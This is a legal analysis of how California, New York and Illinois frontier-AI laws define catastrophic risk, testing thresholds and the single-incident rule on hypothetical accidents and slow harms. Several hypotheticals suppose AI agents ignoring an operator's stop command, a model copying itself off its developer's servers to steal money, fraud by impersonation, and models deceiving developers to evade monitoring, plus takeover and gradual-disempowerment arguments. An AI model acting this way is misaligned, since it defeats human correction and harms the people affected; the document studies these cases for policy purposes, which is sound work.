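*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI-written code has caused outages at four in five organisations. That figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed or how much property was damaged, so it doesn't show how close any outage came to the thresholds.

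Human supervision may also soon decrease. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when a computer system fails and to call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to letting agents run an industrial control system and expects strange failures, though this is a prediction rather than evidence. This arrangement would remove the human supervision that now keeps many errors outside the second kind of named conduct. To qualify, an error would still have to be a cyberattack or resemble a listed crime.

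### A supervised agent in a heat wave

Suppose a utility uses an AI agent, running on a frontier model, to plan rotating power cuts during a heat wave. Control-room staff check each plan and can reject it. The agent misreads an old map, and the staff miss the error. Several districts with many elderly residents lose power for ten hours, and 60 people die from the heat.

The accident meets most of the current definition. The danger is foreseeable and material because blackouts during extreme heat are well known to be deadly. Stone and colleagues (2023) simulated a long, citywide blackout during a heat wave in Phoenix and estimated roughly 13,000 deaths. The agent's plan contributed materially to the deaths, even though people approved it. The 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, and one continuous power cut most naturally counts as a single incident.

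But the agent did not help with a weapon, and it stayed within its limits and under supervision. The accident therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk, and it would not count even if the same mistake killed six thousand people.

The 2025 RAISE text would not have covered the accident, which met neither of its requirements of at least 100 casualties and no meaningful human intervention. SB 1047 could have covered it only if the bill's catch-all clause were read broadly, in which case sixty deaths would probably have been severe enough.

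The conclusion about the current definition assumes that the control-room staff's checks were meaningful oversight. After the November outages, the software executive Amit Shah told Forlini that the person approving an AI-recommended fix "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If the control-room staff had seen only a recommendation, their approval might not have been meaningful oversight, and the accident would be more like the next case.

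### The same agent without supervision

If the agent cuts the power without any human supervision, it meets the oversight condition of the second kind of named conduct, but the current definition also requires a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Planning a power cut badly is not a cyberattack, and a person who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of any of those crimes. The utility may have been careless to leave the agent unsupervised, but the comparison with a crime applies to the model's conduct, not the utility's.

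The answer could change if the agent's records showed that it expected deaths in those districts and cut their power anyway to save money. A person who did that could be guilty of murder in any of the three states, or of reckless assault in New York, because heatstroke injures people before it kills them.

Knowing about the danger would not always make the conduct criminal, though. Grid operators sometimes cut power to some areas to prevent the whole network from collapsing, knowing this puts vulnerable people at risk. An agent that made the same reasonable choice would not have done anything that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have to consider why the agent acted, as well as what it expected to happen.

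SB 1047 covered more of these accidents because it included any crime that required gross negligence. In California, involuntary manslaughter includes causing a death through criminal negligence, a serious departure from ordinary care. Relying once on an old map might not qualify, but ignoring repeated warnings from the districts' electricity meters could. The bill's catch-all clause could also have covered such an accident.

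The 2025 RAISE text still excludes the accident because 60 casualties fall below its threshold of 100. A real heat wave that killed 60 people would probably also make many others seriously ill, and 40 survivors with severe heatstroke would bring the total to 100. Whether the text covered the accident would then depend on whether the agent had been reckless or grossly negligent.

### A faulty update that costs $5 billion

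In a hypothetical case, a security company asks a frontier model to write an update, and an engineer approves it after a short test. The update crashes computers at airlines and hospitals, costing them $5 billion in total. This accident resembles the CrowdStrike outage, except that a model wrote the faulty code.

Like that outage, the accident may not reach the property threshold, because most of the loss is lost business. It would clearly meet the casualty threshold if 51 patients died because hospitals could not treat them in time.

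It would fall outside the current definition with either result, because the model did not engage in any of the named conduct. In ordinary usage, a cyberattack is deliberate. The engineer's approval probably counts as meaningful oversight, though a hurried approval might not. The model also did not evade anyone's control, since the company asked for the update and chose to release it.

The 2025 RAISE text, as archived by AGORA, had broader financial wording and might have covered more of the airlines' losses. It would still have excluded the accident because an engineer intervened. Even without the engineer, it is hard to find a crime that fits. New York criminalizes reckless property damage only if the offender has no right to cause it and no reasonable ground to believe they do, and customers who sign up for automatic updates have agreed to let the company change their computers.

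SB 1047 did not limit "$500,000,000 of damage" to property, so lost business might have counted. Its item on crimes wouldn't have covered an honest programming error, so the accident would again have had to fall under the catch-all clause. Hospital closures would plausibly have qualified as a grave harm to public safety, but the argument would have been much weaker if only the airlines' booking offices had stopped working.

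### A water supply that makes 200 people ill

Water treatment can go badly wrong by accident. In July 1988 a delivery driver in Cornwall, England, emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank and contaminated the water supply of about 20,000 people. Suppose a model runs the chemical pumps at an American treatment plant without supervision. It misinterprets a faulty sensor and adds far too much caustic soda, and 200 people fall seriously ill.

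Serious illness probably counts as serious injury, in which case the casualties exceed every version's threshold. The accident involved a chemical, but it is not a weapons case because nobody created or released a weapon. Under the current definition, the accident could count only if the model's conduct would have been assault. An honest mistake would not be assault in any of the three states.

Suppose instead that other sensors gave clear warnings, and the model kept pumping because it had orders to maintain the flow. A person who consciously ignored those warnings could be guilty of assault in New York. That is less certain in California, and on a literal reading the person would not be guilty in Illinois, because the victims suspected nothing. The outcome therefore depends on which meaning of "assault" a court applies.

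The older texts did not depend on that word. The 2025 RAISE text was not limited to a few named crimes, so it would have covered this accident if it had involved recklessness.

SB 1047 might have covered even the honest mistake. California Penal Code section 347 makes it a crime to "willfully" put a harmful substance into a public water supply if the person should have known that it would injure people who drank it. In California law, "willfully" usually means only that someone acted on purpose, not that they wanted to hurt anyone. The model added the chemical on purpose, so the main question would be whether it should have recognised that the sensor was faulty. The bill's catch-all clause would have provided a second argument for coverage.

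### An agent that ignores a stop command

Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant pushes a reactor past its safe temperature. An operator orders the agent to stop, but it carries on, and the resulting explosion destroys $1.2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone.

The current definition clearly covers only this one of the five accidents. The property damage exceeds $1 billion, and on the most reasonable reading, an agent that receives a stop command and keeps going has evaded its user's control. The agent need not have committed a crime for the accident to be covered. Coverage is less certain if a broken cable kept the command from reaching the agent.

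The explosion that closed Philadelphia's oil refinery in June 2019 caused about $750 million of property damage, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. An AI agent that ignored a stop command and caused that much damage would not meet the current threshold. SB 1047 set the threshold at $500 million, to be adjusted yearly for inflation along with its training-cost figures.

The 2025 RAISE text had no separate category for evading control, so it would have covered the explosion only if the agent's conduct resembled a crime. The agent had no right to keep running the reactor after the operator ordered it to stop, so continuing could amount to reckless damage to property in New York. A developer might have argued that the order counted as human intervention, but an order with no effect is hard to call meaningful intervention. SB 1047 would probably have covered the accident, either as a crime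 similar to vandalism or through its catch-all clause, because an explosion at a chemical plant threatens public safety.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would also have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. When shutting one down, they would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. None of the three current laws requires a developer to be able to shut down its models.

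### The verdicts compared

In the table, "depends" marks an answer that rests on disputed wording or on what the model knew.

| Accident | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE text | Current shared definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agent misdirects the grid; 60 die | Depends on the catch-all clause | No: too few casualties, and people supervised | No: no named conduct |
| Unsupervised agent does the same; 60 die | Depends on gross negligence or the catch-all clause | No: too few casualties | No if an honest mistake; depends if the agent recognised the danger |
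| Faulty update costs $5 billion | Depends on the catch-all clause | No: a person intervened, and no crime fits | No: no named conduct, and perhaps too little property damage |
| Model misdoses water; 200 seriously ill | Probably yes | Depends on recklessness or gross negligence | No if an honest mistake; depends on the meaning of "assault" if reckless |
| Agent ignores a stop command; $1.2 billion of damage | Probably yes | Depends on recklessness and on what counts as intervention | Yes if the command reached the agent; otherwise depends on the meaning of "evading" |

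Both older texts were broader than the current definition in some respects. SB 1047 could have covered all five accidents on a broad reading of its catch-all clause. The 2025 RAISE text had no such clause, and its higher casualty threshold excluded both grid accidents. However, it covered reckless conduct, which the current list omits. The current definition is clearer than either older text about the ignored stop command because it explicitly includes evading control.

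### Why the list leaves out ordinary malfunctions

The list mostly covers acts that require a capable model, such as giving expert help with a weapon, breaking into a computer network or getting past a barrier. In most of the accidents above, by contrast, the model fails at a task that everyone wanted it to do.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar distinction between risks from a model's competence and risks from its failures. The paper examines six commonly discussed catastrophic risks. Three closely match the list in the state laws: weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. Chin classifies all three as risks from competence and chose them because AI companies already test for the abilities behind them. None of the six is an ordinary infrastructure accident, although Chin says the selection is not exhaustive.

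The duties in the laws have the same emphasis. The New York State Senate text, like the other two, refers to "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A company can test whether a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent, but listing every way the model might misread a map or a sensor is much harder, especially when customers will connect it to equipment the company has never seen.

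That is a reasonable argument for starting with dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that accidents are less serious. Chin draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into disasters that nobody foresaw. The 2003 blackout fits this description well. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but utilities will probably trust it with more equipment and watch it less closely.

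### Does existing law already cover these accidents?

A defender of the narrow definition can reply that other laws already deal with dangerous accidents. Power companies, waterworks and chemical plants have their own regulators, and injured people can sue. All three AI laws leave those regulatory duties and rights to sue in place, including for accidents the definition leaves out.

The reply is strongest for chemical plants, because federal workplace rules require plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to review the safety effects of new technology before they introduce it. A plant covered by those rules would have to review the safety effects of an AI controller before letting it run a reactor.

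Other sectors have looser requirements. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid mandatory, including training and certification for grid operators. A 2018 federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to review every five years the resilience of their automated systems and their handling of chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some AI software for diagnosing or treating patients, but it does not usually review the general computer systems that a hospital needs to stay open. No general federal rule required CrowdStrike to have anyone outside the company check its update.

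Lawsuits also give companies a reason to be careful. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But victims of infrastructure failures often face other obstacles. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on dark stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout and sued the electricity company, Consolidated Edison. New York's highest court rejected his claim against the company because the landlord, not the tenant, had the contract for electricity in that part of the building. The court feared the company might otherwise owe damages to millions of people.

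Contracts can also limit what a victim recovers. Delta put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract with Delta capped any payment at less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence.

A developer might avoid liability altogether by arguing that its model is a sound, general-purpose component and that the utility or its software supplier created the danger. American product-liability law generally protects the maker of such a component when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The victims would answer that a model which ignores clear sensor warnings is itself defective, but they would have to prove it.

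The reply is weakest on who must assess the model beforehand. In the water and chemical cases, that duty falls on the company that runs the plant. In the grid cases, the utility must meet reliability standards, but these don't require the developer to test the model for grid work. For the faulty update, perhaps nobody has a specific duty to assess the model. The AI laws would require the developer to assess it only if the danger met their definition. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test for all five dangers if courts had read its catch-all clause broadly.

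Leaving much of the safety work to the plant's operator makes some sense, because the operator knows which valves are dangerous and which districts have many elderly residents. But the operator can't see how the developer trained the model, and may never learn how the same model failed elsewhere. The developer can test the model's general behaviour in thousands of simulations, including how it handles conflicting sensor readings and whether it stops on command. Those tests matter more as more utilities buy the same model, because a single weakness could then cause failures in many places.

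Chin similarly argues that developers' work to manage AI risks is necessary but not sufficient. Existing law puts most of the duty to check for ordinary malfunctions on the companies that use the models. None of the three AI laws requires a developer to test how its model handles a faulty water sensor if the foreseeable danger is an unintentional error. The developer may still choose to run the test, and a jury might later find it negligent if it didn't.

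## The single-incident requirement and harms that build up slowly

A model can steal well over a billion dollars with nobody supervising it and still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, if it steals the money in many separate incidents. The deaths, injuries or property damage must arise from "a single incident". Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the harm done in each incident, and T the threshold. The laws then require

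max(h₁, h₂, …) > T

rather than

h₁ + h₂ + … > T

None of the three laws defines where one incident ends and the next begins. The single-incident requirement applies to the incident, so the resulting harm can occur over time. If a group releases a nerve agent once and people die of it over the following year, all the deaths arise from one release.

California's SB 53 counts a loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident. Such a loss of control could last for weeks, so an incident need not be brief. But an incident report must include "the date" of the incident, which suits a distinct event better than a pattern that builds up over a year.

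The drafting history is a stronger clue. The July 2025 draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed also covered a single "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text does not, and the committee gave no reason for the change in its September analysis. California courts usually treat the removal of words from a bill as strong evidence that the final law doesn't cover what those words covered. A plan made up of many separate events therefore probably doesn't count as a single incident. New York and Illinois copied the shorter phrase. Their courts could consult California's drafts but don't have to follow them.

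### How insurance law counts incidents

Courts have had to count incidents in insurance disputes for more than a century, because many policies set a maximum payment or a deductible for each "accident" or "occurrence".

Some courts have counted occurrences by their effects, treating each victim's injury as a separate occurrence. In *South Staffordshire Tramways* (1891), an English tramcar overturned and injured about 40 people. The tram company's insurance policy paid up to £250 for "any one accident", and the court held that each injured person had suffered a separate accident. Few American courts count this way today.

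Most American courts count causes instead. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), an oil company claimed for hundreds of diesel thefts, each smaller than its deductible. A California appeals court held that the thefts could be one occurrence if they were all part of one scheme. Counting causes doesn't always combine losses, though. In *Nicor v. Associated Electric* (2006), a gas company had contaminated nearly 200 Illinois homes with mercury while replacing old equipment. The Illinois Supreme Court treated each home as a separate occurrence because each spill had its own immediate cause.

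New York's courts use an "unfortunate event" test, which falls between these two methods. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out the test's two steps in *National Liability & Fire Insurance Co. v. Itzkowitz* (2015). A court first identifies the incident that gave rise to liability, and "the cause should not be conflated with the incident". If there were several incidents, it then considers how close they were in time and place, and whether an unbroken chain of causes connected them.

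In that case, the raised box of a dump truck hit a highway overpass, broke off and came to rest in a traffic lane. A car ran into it perhaps 30 seconds later, and a second car hit it perhaps a few seconds after that. The court counted three accidents. All three resulted from the same careless act, but the damage to the overpass did not cause the later collisions, and the first car's collision did not cause the second car's. The court thought the two car collisions might have been one accident if the first car had bounced off the box into the second.

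New York's highest court applied the test to a much larger group of victims in 2007, in *Appalachian Insurance Company v. General Electric Company*. General Electric (GE) had sold steam turbines with asbestos insulation, and hundreds of thousands of people claimed that the asbestos had harmed them. According to Mondaq's *New York High Court Links Number of Occurrences to Individual Asbestos Exposure*, GE in effect had to pay the first $5 million for each occurrence itself. It therefore argued that all the claims arose from a single occurrence, its failure to warn people about asbestos. The court disagreed and counted each person's exposure as a separate occurrence, because the exposures had taken place at tens of thousands of sites over several decades.

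GE's claims could pass the $5 million mark only if it added them together, and someone trying to fit a widespread AI harm into the statutory definition is in a similar position. New York courts have resisted combining claims this way even when the harm had one source. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*, Rivera (2013) explained that one priest's repeated abuse of one child amounted to multiple occurrences.

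These cases are only a guide, because insurance policies are contracts and courts read them for what the parties intended. The parties can also agree on another way of counting, as *Mt. McKinley Ins. Co. v Corning Inc* confirms. A legislature can likewise choose how to count, as California's July draft did. Counting also serves a different purpose in insurance, where dividing a disaster into more occurrences can bring its victims more money. Dividing an AI disaster into more incidents can only take it out of the definition.

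### The World Trade Center litigation

The insurance payout for the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001 depended on this kind of count. Larry Silverstein's company had leased the complex less than two months earlier and insured it for about $3.5 billion "per occurrence" with some two dozen insurers. Two hijacked planes hit the two towers 16 minutes apart, as part of one plan. Silverstein could recover up to about $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence, and up to about $7 billion if they were two.

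Only one insurer had issued a final policy, so the number of occurrences depended on the draft wording each of the others had accepted. Silverstein's broker had circulated a form that combined all losses from "one cause or … one series of similar causes", regardless of how long the losses took to occur. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a federal appeals court held that no reasonable jury could find two occurrences under this form. But Travelers, another insurer, had used a form that didn't define "occurrence". The court held that reasonable jurors could find either one occurrence or two under that form, and could hear evidence of what the parties had meant.

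One jury then found that nearly half of the insurers were liable for only one occurrence, and a second jury found that nine others could be liable for two (Business Insurance, *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts*, 2006). The second verdict could double what Silverstein recovered from those nine, to $2.2 billion (Insurance Journal, 2004). The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, and Claims Journal (2006) put the amount due to Silverstein at about $4.6 billion.

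Like the Travelers form, the AI laws leave the decisive word undefined. Suppose an unsupervised model deliberately drives two trucks into two crowds, 16 minutes apart, and kills 30 people with each. The 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50 only if the attack counts as one incident. Most people would call a coordinated attack like this a single incident, and a court probably would too. The answer is much less clear when a model harms people in thousands of places over several months.

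### A fraud that takes $600 from each of two million people

Suppose an unsupervised model poses as a tax office and, in separate conversations, persuades two million people to pay it $600 each. If a person did this, it would be theft by false pretense, and the losses would total $1.2 billion.

If a court counts causes, the fraud can be one incident, because one scheme produced every loss. California's diesel case supports this view. If a court counts effects, there are two million incidents of $600 each. New York's test probably gives the same result as counting effects, because the victims pay at different times and places, and one victim's payment doesn't cause the next.

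The fraud is therefore probably outside the definition, because in ordinary English it is a scheme, and the legislature removed the word "scheme." A California court could still decide otherwise, since SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally, but that would in effect restore the deleted word.

If the model instead broke into a payment company one night and moved $600 out of each of two million accounts, the fraud would most likely count as a single incident both by cause and under New York's test. The victims and losses would be the same, but every transfer would follow from one break-in.

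In either case, dividing the harm into even a few incidents can put each one below the threshold. Splitting the $1.2 billion into two equal incidents, for example, leaves $600 million in each. Most real fraud also resembles the separate conversations more than the break-in. In 2024 the FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 each.

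### One error in 60 hospitals

Suppose a model runs drug pumps in 60 hospitals, and the same flaw makes it give one patient in each hospital a fatal dose. A simple dosing error would fail the conduct requirement, as most of the infrastructure accidents above do, whether a court counted the deaths as one incident or many. To test the single-incident requirement alone, suppose also that a nurse in each hospital orders the pump to stop and the model keeps giving the drug, evading its user's control.

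New York has a close precedent in *ExxonMobil Corp. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2008). ExxonMobil had sold a defective resin for municipal water systems and a defective lubricant for aircraft engines, and it wanted to combine the resulting claims. The court held that making and selling the products was not a single occurrence, because each installation of the resin and each use of the lubricant had exposed a different customer to harm, on different dates over many years. By that reasoning, the flaw in the model is like the flaw in the resin, and the harm at each hospital is a separate incident.

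A court that counts causes could treat the flaw as the single cause of all 60 deaths, or it could follow the Illinois mercury case and find a separate cause in each hospital.

The AI laws require the harm to arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the named things. This wording suggests a better method, counting incidents by what the model does. A flaw is not something the model does, and one act can have many victims. If 60 pumps each ignore a different nurse, the model has evaded control 60 times, with one death each time. If a single copy of the model controls all the pumps from one server and ignores one command to shut down, it has evaded control once, and all 60 deaths count toward that incident.

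| Case | Counting causes | Counting effects | New York's test | Counting the model's acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud through separate conversations | One incident | Two million | Two million | Probably many |
| Fraud through one break-in | One | Two million | Probably one | One |
| 60 pumps ignore 60 nurses | One or 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One server ignores one command | One | 60 | Probably one | One |

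Counting acts makes the result depend on how the hospitals set up their computers, which seems a poor measure of danger. It also means that if central control of many hospitals is foreseeable, the developer has to assess that arrangement even if most hospitals would never use it.

An escaped model may be the main exception to the exclusion of slow harm. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's servers in January and then steals $100 million a month for a year. Each theft is far below the threshold, but the escape is a single act of evading control, and all $1.2 billion of losses arguably arise from it. A developer would reply that each theft is a separate incident, but the escape is the better starting point because evading control is itself on the list and the later thefts would have been impossible without it.

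It can also be unclear how many incidents a weapons attack involves. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters posted them in two batches about three weeks apart. If a model had given expert help once, in making the powder, a court could count that help as a single incident or count each release separately.

### Slow, diffuse and non-physical harm

People often describe the harms outside the definition as "gradual" or "societal". These words combine three properties, each of which affects a different part of the definition. A harm is slow if it is spread over time, diffuse if it is spread over many people, and non-physical, in the sense used here, if it involves no death, injury or property loss.

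Harm that builds up slowly fails the single-incident requirement only if it comes from a succession of events. Harm from a single release of a slow-acting poison meets the requirement. A model that deliberately adds a little poison to one town's water every day for a year is a harder case, because a court could count one incident or 365 separate ones.

No element of the definition automatically excludes diffuse harm. Property losses add up across any number of owners, as the payment-company break-in shows. Injuries add up too, but only serious ones count, so mild headaches in ten million people would add nothing to the casualty total. In practice, diffuse harm usually falls outside the definition because the model reaches each person through a separate event.

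Non-physical harm does not meet the casualty or damage threshold, however sudden it is. If an unsupervised model altered the vote count and changed the result of an election in one night, that would be a cyberattack in a single incident. But it would cause no casualties, and the only property loss would be the cost of repairing the computers.

The harms that critics most often say the laws overlook combine these properties in different ways:

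| Harm | Slow? | Diffuse? | Non-physical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biased decisions at scale | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Mass persuasion | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Job loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first |

### Deaths linked to chatbot use

By the end of 2025, lawsuits and news reports had linked at least a dozen deaths to conversations with chatbots. The victims included Juliana Peralta, 13, and Sewell Setzer, 14, who used the companion service Character.AI and died by suicide in November 2023 and February 2024. Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In November 2025, families filed four more lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides. A December suit concerned a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly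 reinforced his delusions.

A link between a chatbot and a death doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Raine's parents alleged that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and helped him draft a note. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The documented deaths are well below 50, but the number of people at risk is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If the chatbot's replies led to one additional death for every 10,000 of these users, 120 more people would die each week. Nobody has measured the true rate, and a chatbot that refers people to a crisis line may also prevent deaths. Still, the total could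 exceed the threshold many times over without any single incident killing more than one or two people.

The deaths would probably fail the conduct requirement as well. Encouraging or aiding a suicide can be a crime, but California has a separate offence for it and New York treats intentionally causing or aiding a suicide as manslaughter, and neither offence is on the list. A family could argue that a chatbot evades its developer's control when it departs from its safety training. That argument is weak where the training failed to produce the behaviour the developer wanted, because the model did not get past any barrier or ignore any command. Some of the chatbots involved may not have been frontier models, since smaller companies can run a companion service with far less computing power.

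### Biased decisions, persuasion and lost jobs

Biased software can harm many people before anyone notices a pattern. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. This money counts as property, but the authority took it in thousands of separate decisions. If a frontier model had made those decisions, its conduct would also have had to resemble theft to meet the definition, and theft requires more than an honest mistake about what someone owes.

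Other biased decisions deprive people of an opportunity rather than money they already have. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and other applicants over 40. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Even if a large share of those rejections had been unlawful, the harm would count as zero dollars under the definition, because a job that someone never got is not lost property.

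Persuasion is further from the definition. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The training and prompting methods that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A change of opinion is not an injury, and political persuasion isn't one of the listed crimes, even when it relies on false statements. If a persuasion campaign led to a riot that killed 60 people, the deaths would meet the threshold, but they would count only if the model had also done one of the things the definition lists.

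Job loss meets none of the main elements of the definitions. An employee normally has no property right in future wages, employers dismiss people in many separate decisions, and replacing a worker with a machine is not a crime. Job loss can still contribute to deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) studied experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and found death rates 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the following year. If AI caused layoffs on a similar scale, the additional deaths could far exceed 50. But they would result from many separate layoffs, and in each one the model would have been doing ordinary work.

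### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a more general account of what a focus on single events can miss. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a highly capable system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms that interact and wear down a society's ability to recover. For example, manipulation weakens trust, which makes it harder to respond to cyberattacks. Those attacks then damage an economy that automation has already made unstable. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

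The statutory definition fits decisive risks much better than harms that build up slowly. When harms build up, it might cover the final shock, if that was a single incident involving conduct the statute names, but not the earlier harms that made the shock so destructive. A developer that asked only whether its model could cause the shock would also underestimate the danger, because the number of deaths would depend on how much damage society had already suffered.

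*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found similar gaps in the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. That policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which left out indirect causes, such as an arms race, and groups of models that were each below the threshold but together exceeded it. The state laws partly cover indirect causes, since the developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm. They don't cover groups of models, because each developer assesses its own models, one incident at a time.

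Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns that the results might not apply to the real world. This is a serious problem for any law that would require companies to forecast accumulative risk, since no laboratory test measures, for example, how much one model adds to a loss of public trust.

Chin also treats slow harm as a separate danger and distinguishes gradual from sudden loss of control. Chin differs from the state laws partly because Chin counts "severe disruption to the social and political global order" as a catastrophe, while the laws count only casualties and property damage.

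### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the most detailed argument that slow change alone could be catastrophic. It first explains why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People can influence them by voting, buying and protesting, and these institutions also depend on people. Companies need employees and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

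If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to keep people satisfied. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich governments can neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Competition makes it hard to opt out, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

The three systems can also weaken one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and people in a culture shaped by AI may come to believe the change is harmless. Even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone, people might over time lose the power to reverse the change and, eventually, the means to meet their basic needs.

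The main objection is that people would still own the machines and make the laws. If AI systems do what their owners and users want, people could use them to notice the danger and agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues answer that legal control may mean little once nobody can follow the decisions or bear the consequences of rejecting them. Much depends on whether people can cooperate while they still have influence, and past attempts at cooperation have both succeeded and failed. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how likely or how fast the process would be.

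The definition excludes this process at almost every step. There is no single incident, and any deaths or property losses would have no clear starting point by the time they could be counted. Each system also does what its user asks, which is the opposite of evading control. A developer could foresee the whole process, judge it more dangerous than any cyberattack, and still have no duty to mention it in its frontier AI framework.

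### Leaving slow harms to other laws

There is a good case for addressing many of these harms in other laws. California did this for companion chatbots in October 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 243 two weeks after signing SB 53. SB 243 has no computing or casualty threshold. It applies to operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer-service bots.

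Under SB 243, an operator must have a procedure to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

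These duties suit the problem better than a frontier AI framework would. They apply from the first conversation, whether or not 50 people have died or the deaths count as one incident. The reports go to an office with expertise in suicide, and victims can sue over violations, whereas they cannot sue over violations of the frontier laws. Adding every such harm to the definition of catastrophic risk could also distract developers from rare disasters, which would have no early victims to alert anyone to the danger.

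The weakness of this approach is that a specific law usually comes after the harm it addresses. SB 243 came nearly two years after the first death linked to Character.AI. It also covers only one of the ways a model can hurt people, and no office is responsible for adding up the effects of all of them.

Other slow harms have less protection, and some have almost none:

- Biased decisions have substantial coverage. Federal and state discrimination laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, California adopted specific rules on automated hiring tools in 2025, and Illinois passed a law on employers' use of AI that took effect in January 2026.
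- Mass persuasion has partial coverage. California bans the use of a bot to influence a vote if the user means to deceive people about its being artificial. But openly artificial persuasion is mostly lawful, and constitutional protection for speech limits what states can prohibit. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds.
- Job loss has laws about its consequences. Many employers must give 60 or 90 days' notice of a mass layoff, and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost wages. These laws apply to individual employers and workers, and do not make a model's developer assess its total effect on employment.
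- Gradual loss of human influence has no comparable law. Competition law can restrain a dominant company, and election law protects the right to vote, but neither deals with institutions that slowly stop needing people.

Legislators could leave harm from chatbots out of SB 53 and regulate it separately within the same month. A law against gradual disempowerment would be much harder to write, because the process may consist entirely of lawful decisions that make sense to the people who make them.

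## What the laws reach without the threshold

A frontier developer must tell the state about some accidents that hurt only one person. This duty depends on a second defined term, "critical safety incident", which covers the same four kinds of event in all three laws:

| Incident | Harm required | Depends on "catastrophic risk"? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission | One death or bodily injury | No |
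| Loss of control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | Yes: the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Most of the limits in the definition of catastrophic risk don't apply to stolen weights or loss of control. Neither requires conduct listed in the definition, a foreseeable danger, more than one victim or a serious injury, so one person's broken finger is enough. If 60 drug pumps in 60 hospitals each kill a patient by running on after a nurse orders them to stop, the deaths probably don't add up to a catastrophic risk, because they come from separate incidents. The developer would still have to report each death, since each pump was out of control on almost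 any reading.

These laws still don't require developers to report ordinary malfunctions. If a supervised agent's bad plan for power cuts kills 60 people in a heat wave, its developer has nothing to report, because nobody has lost control of the agent.

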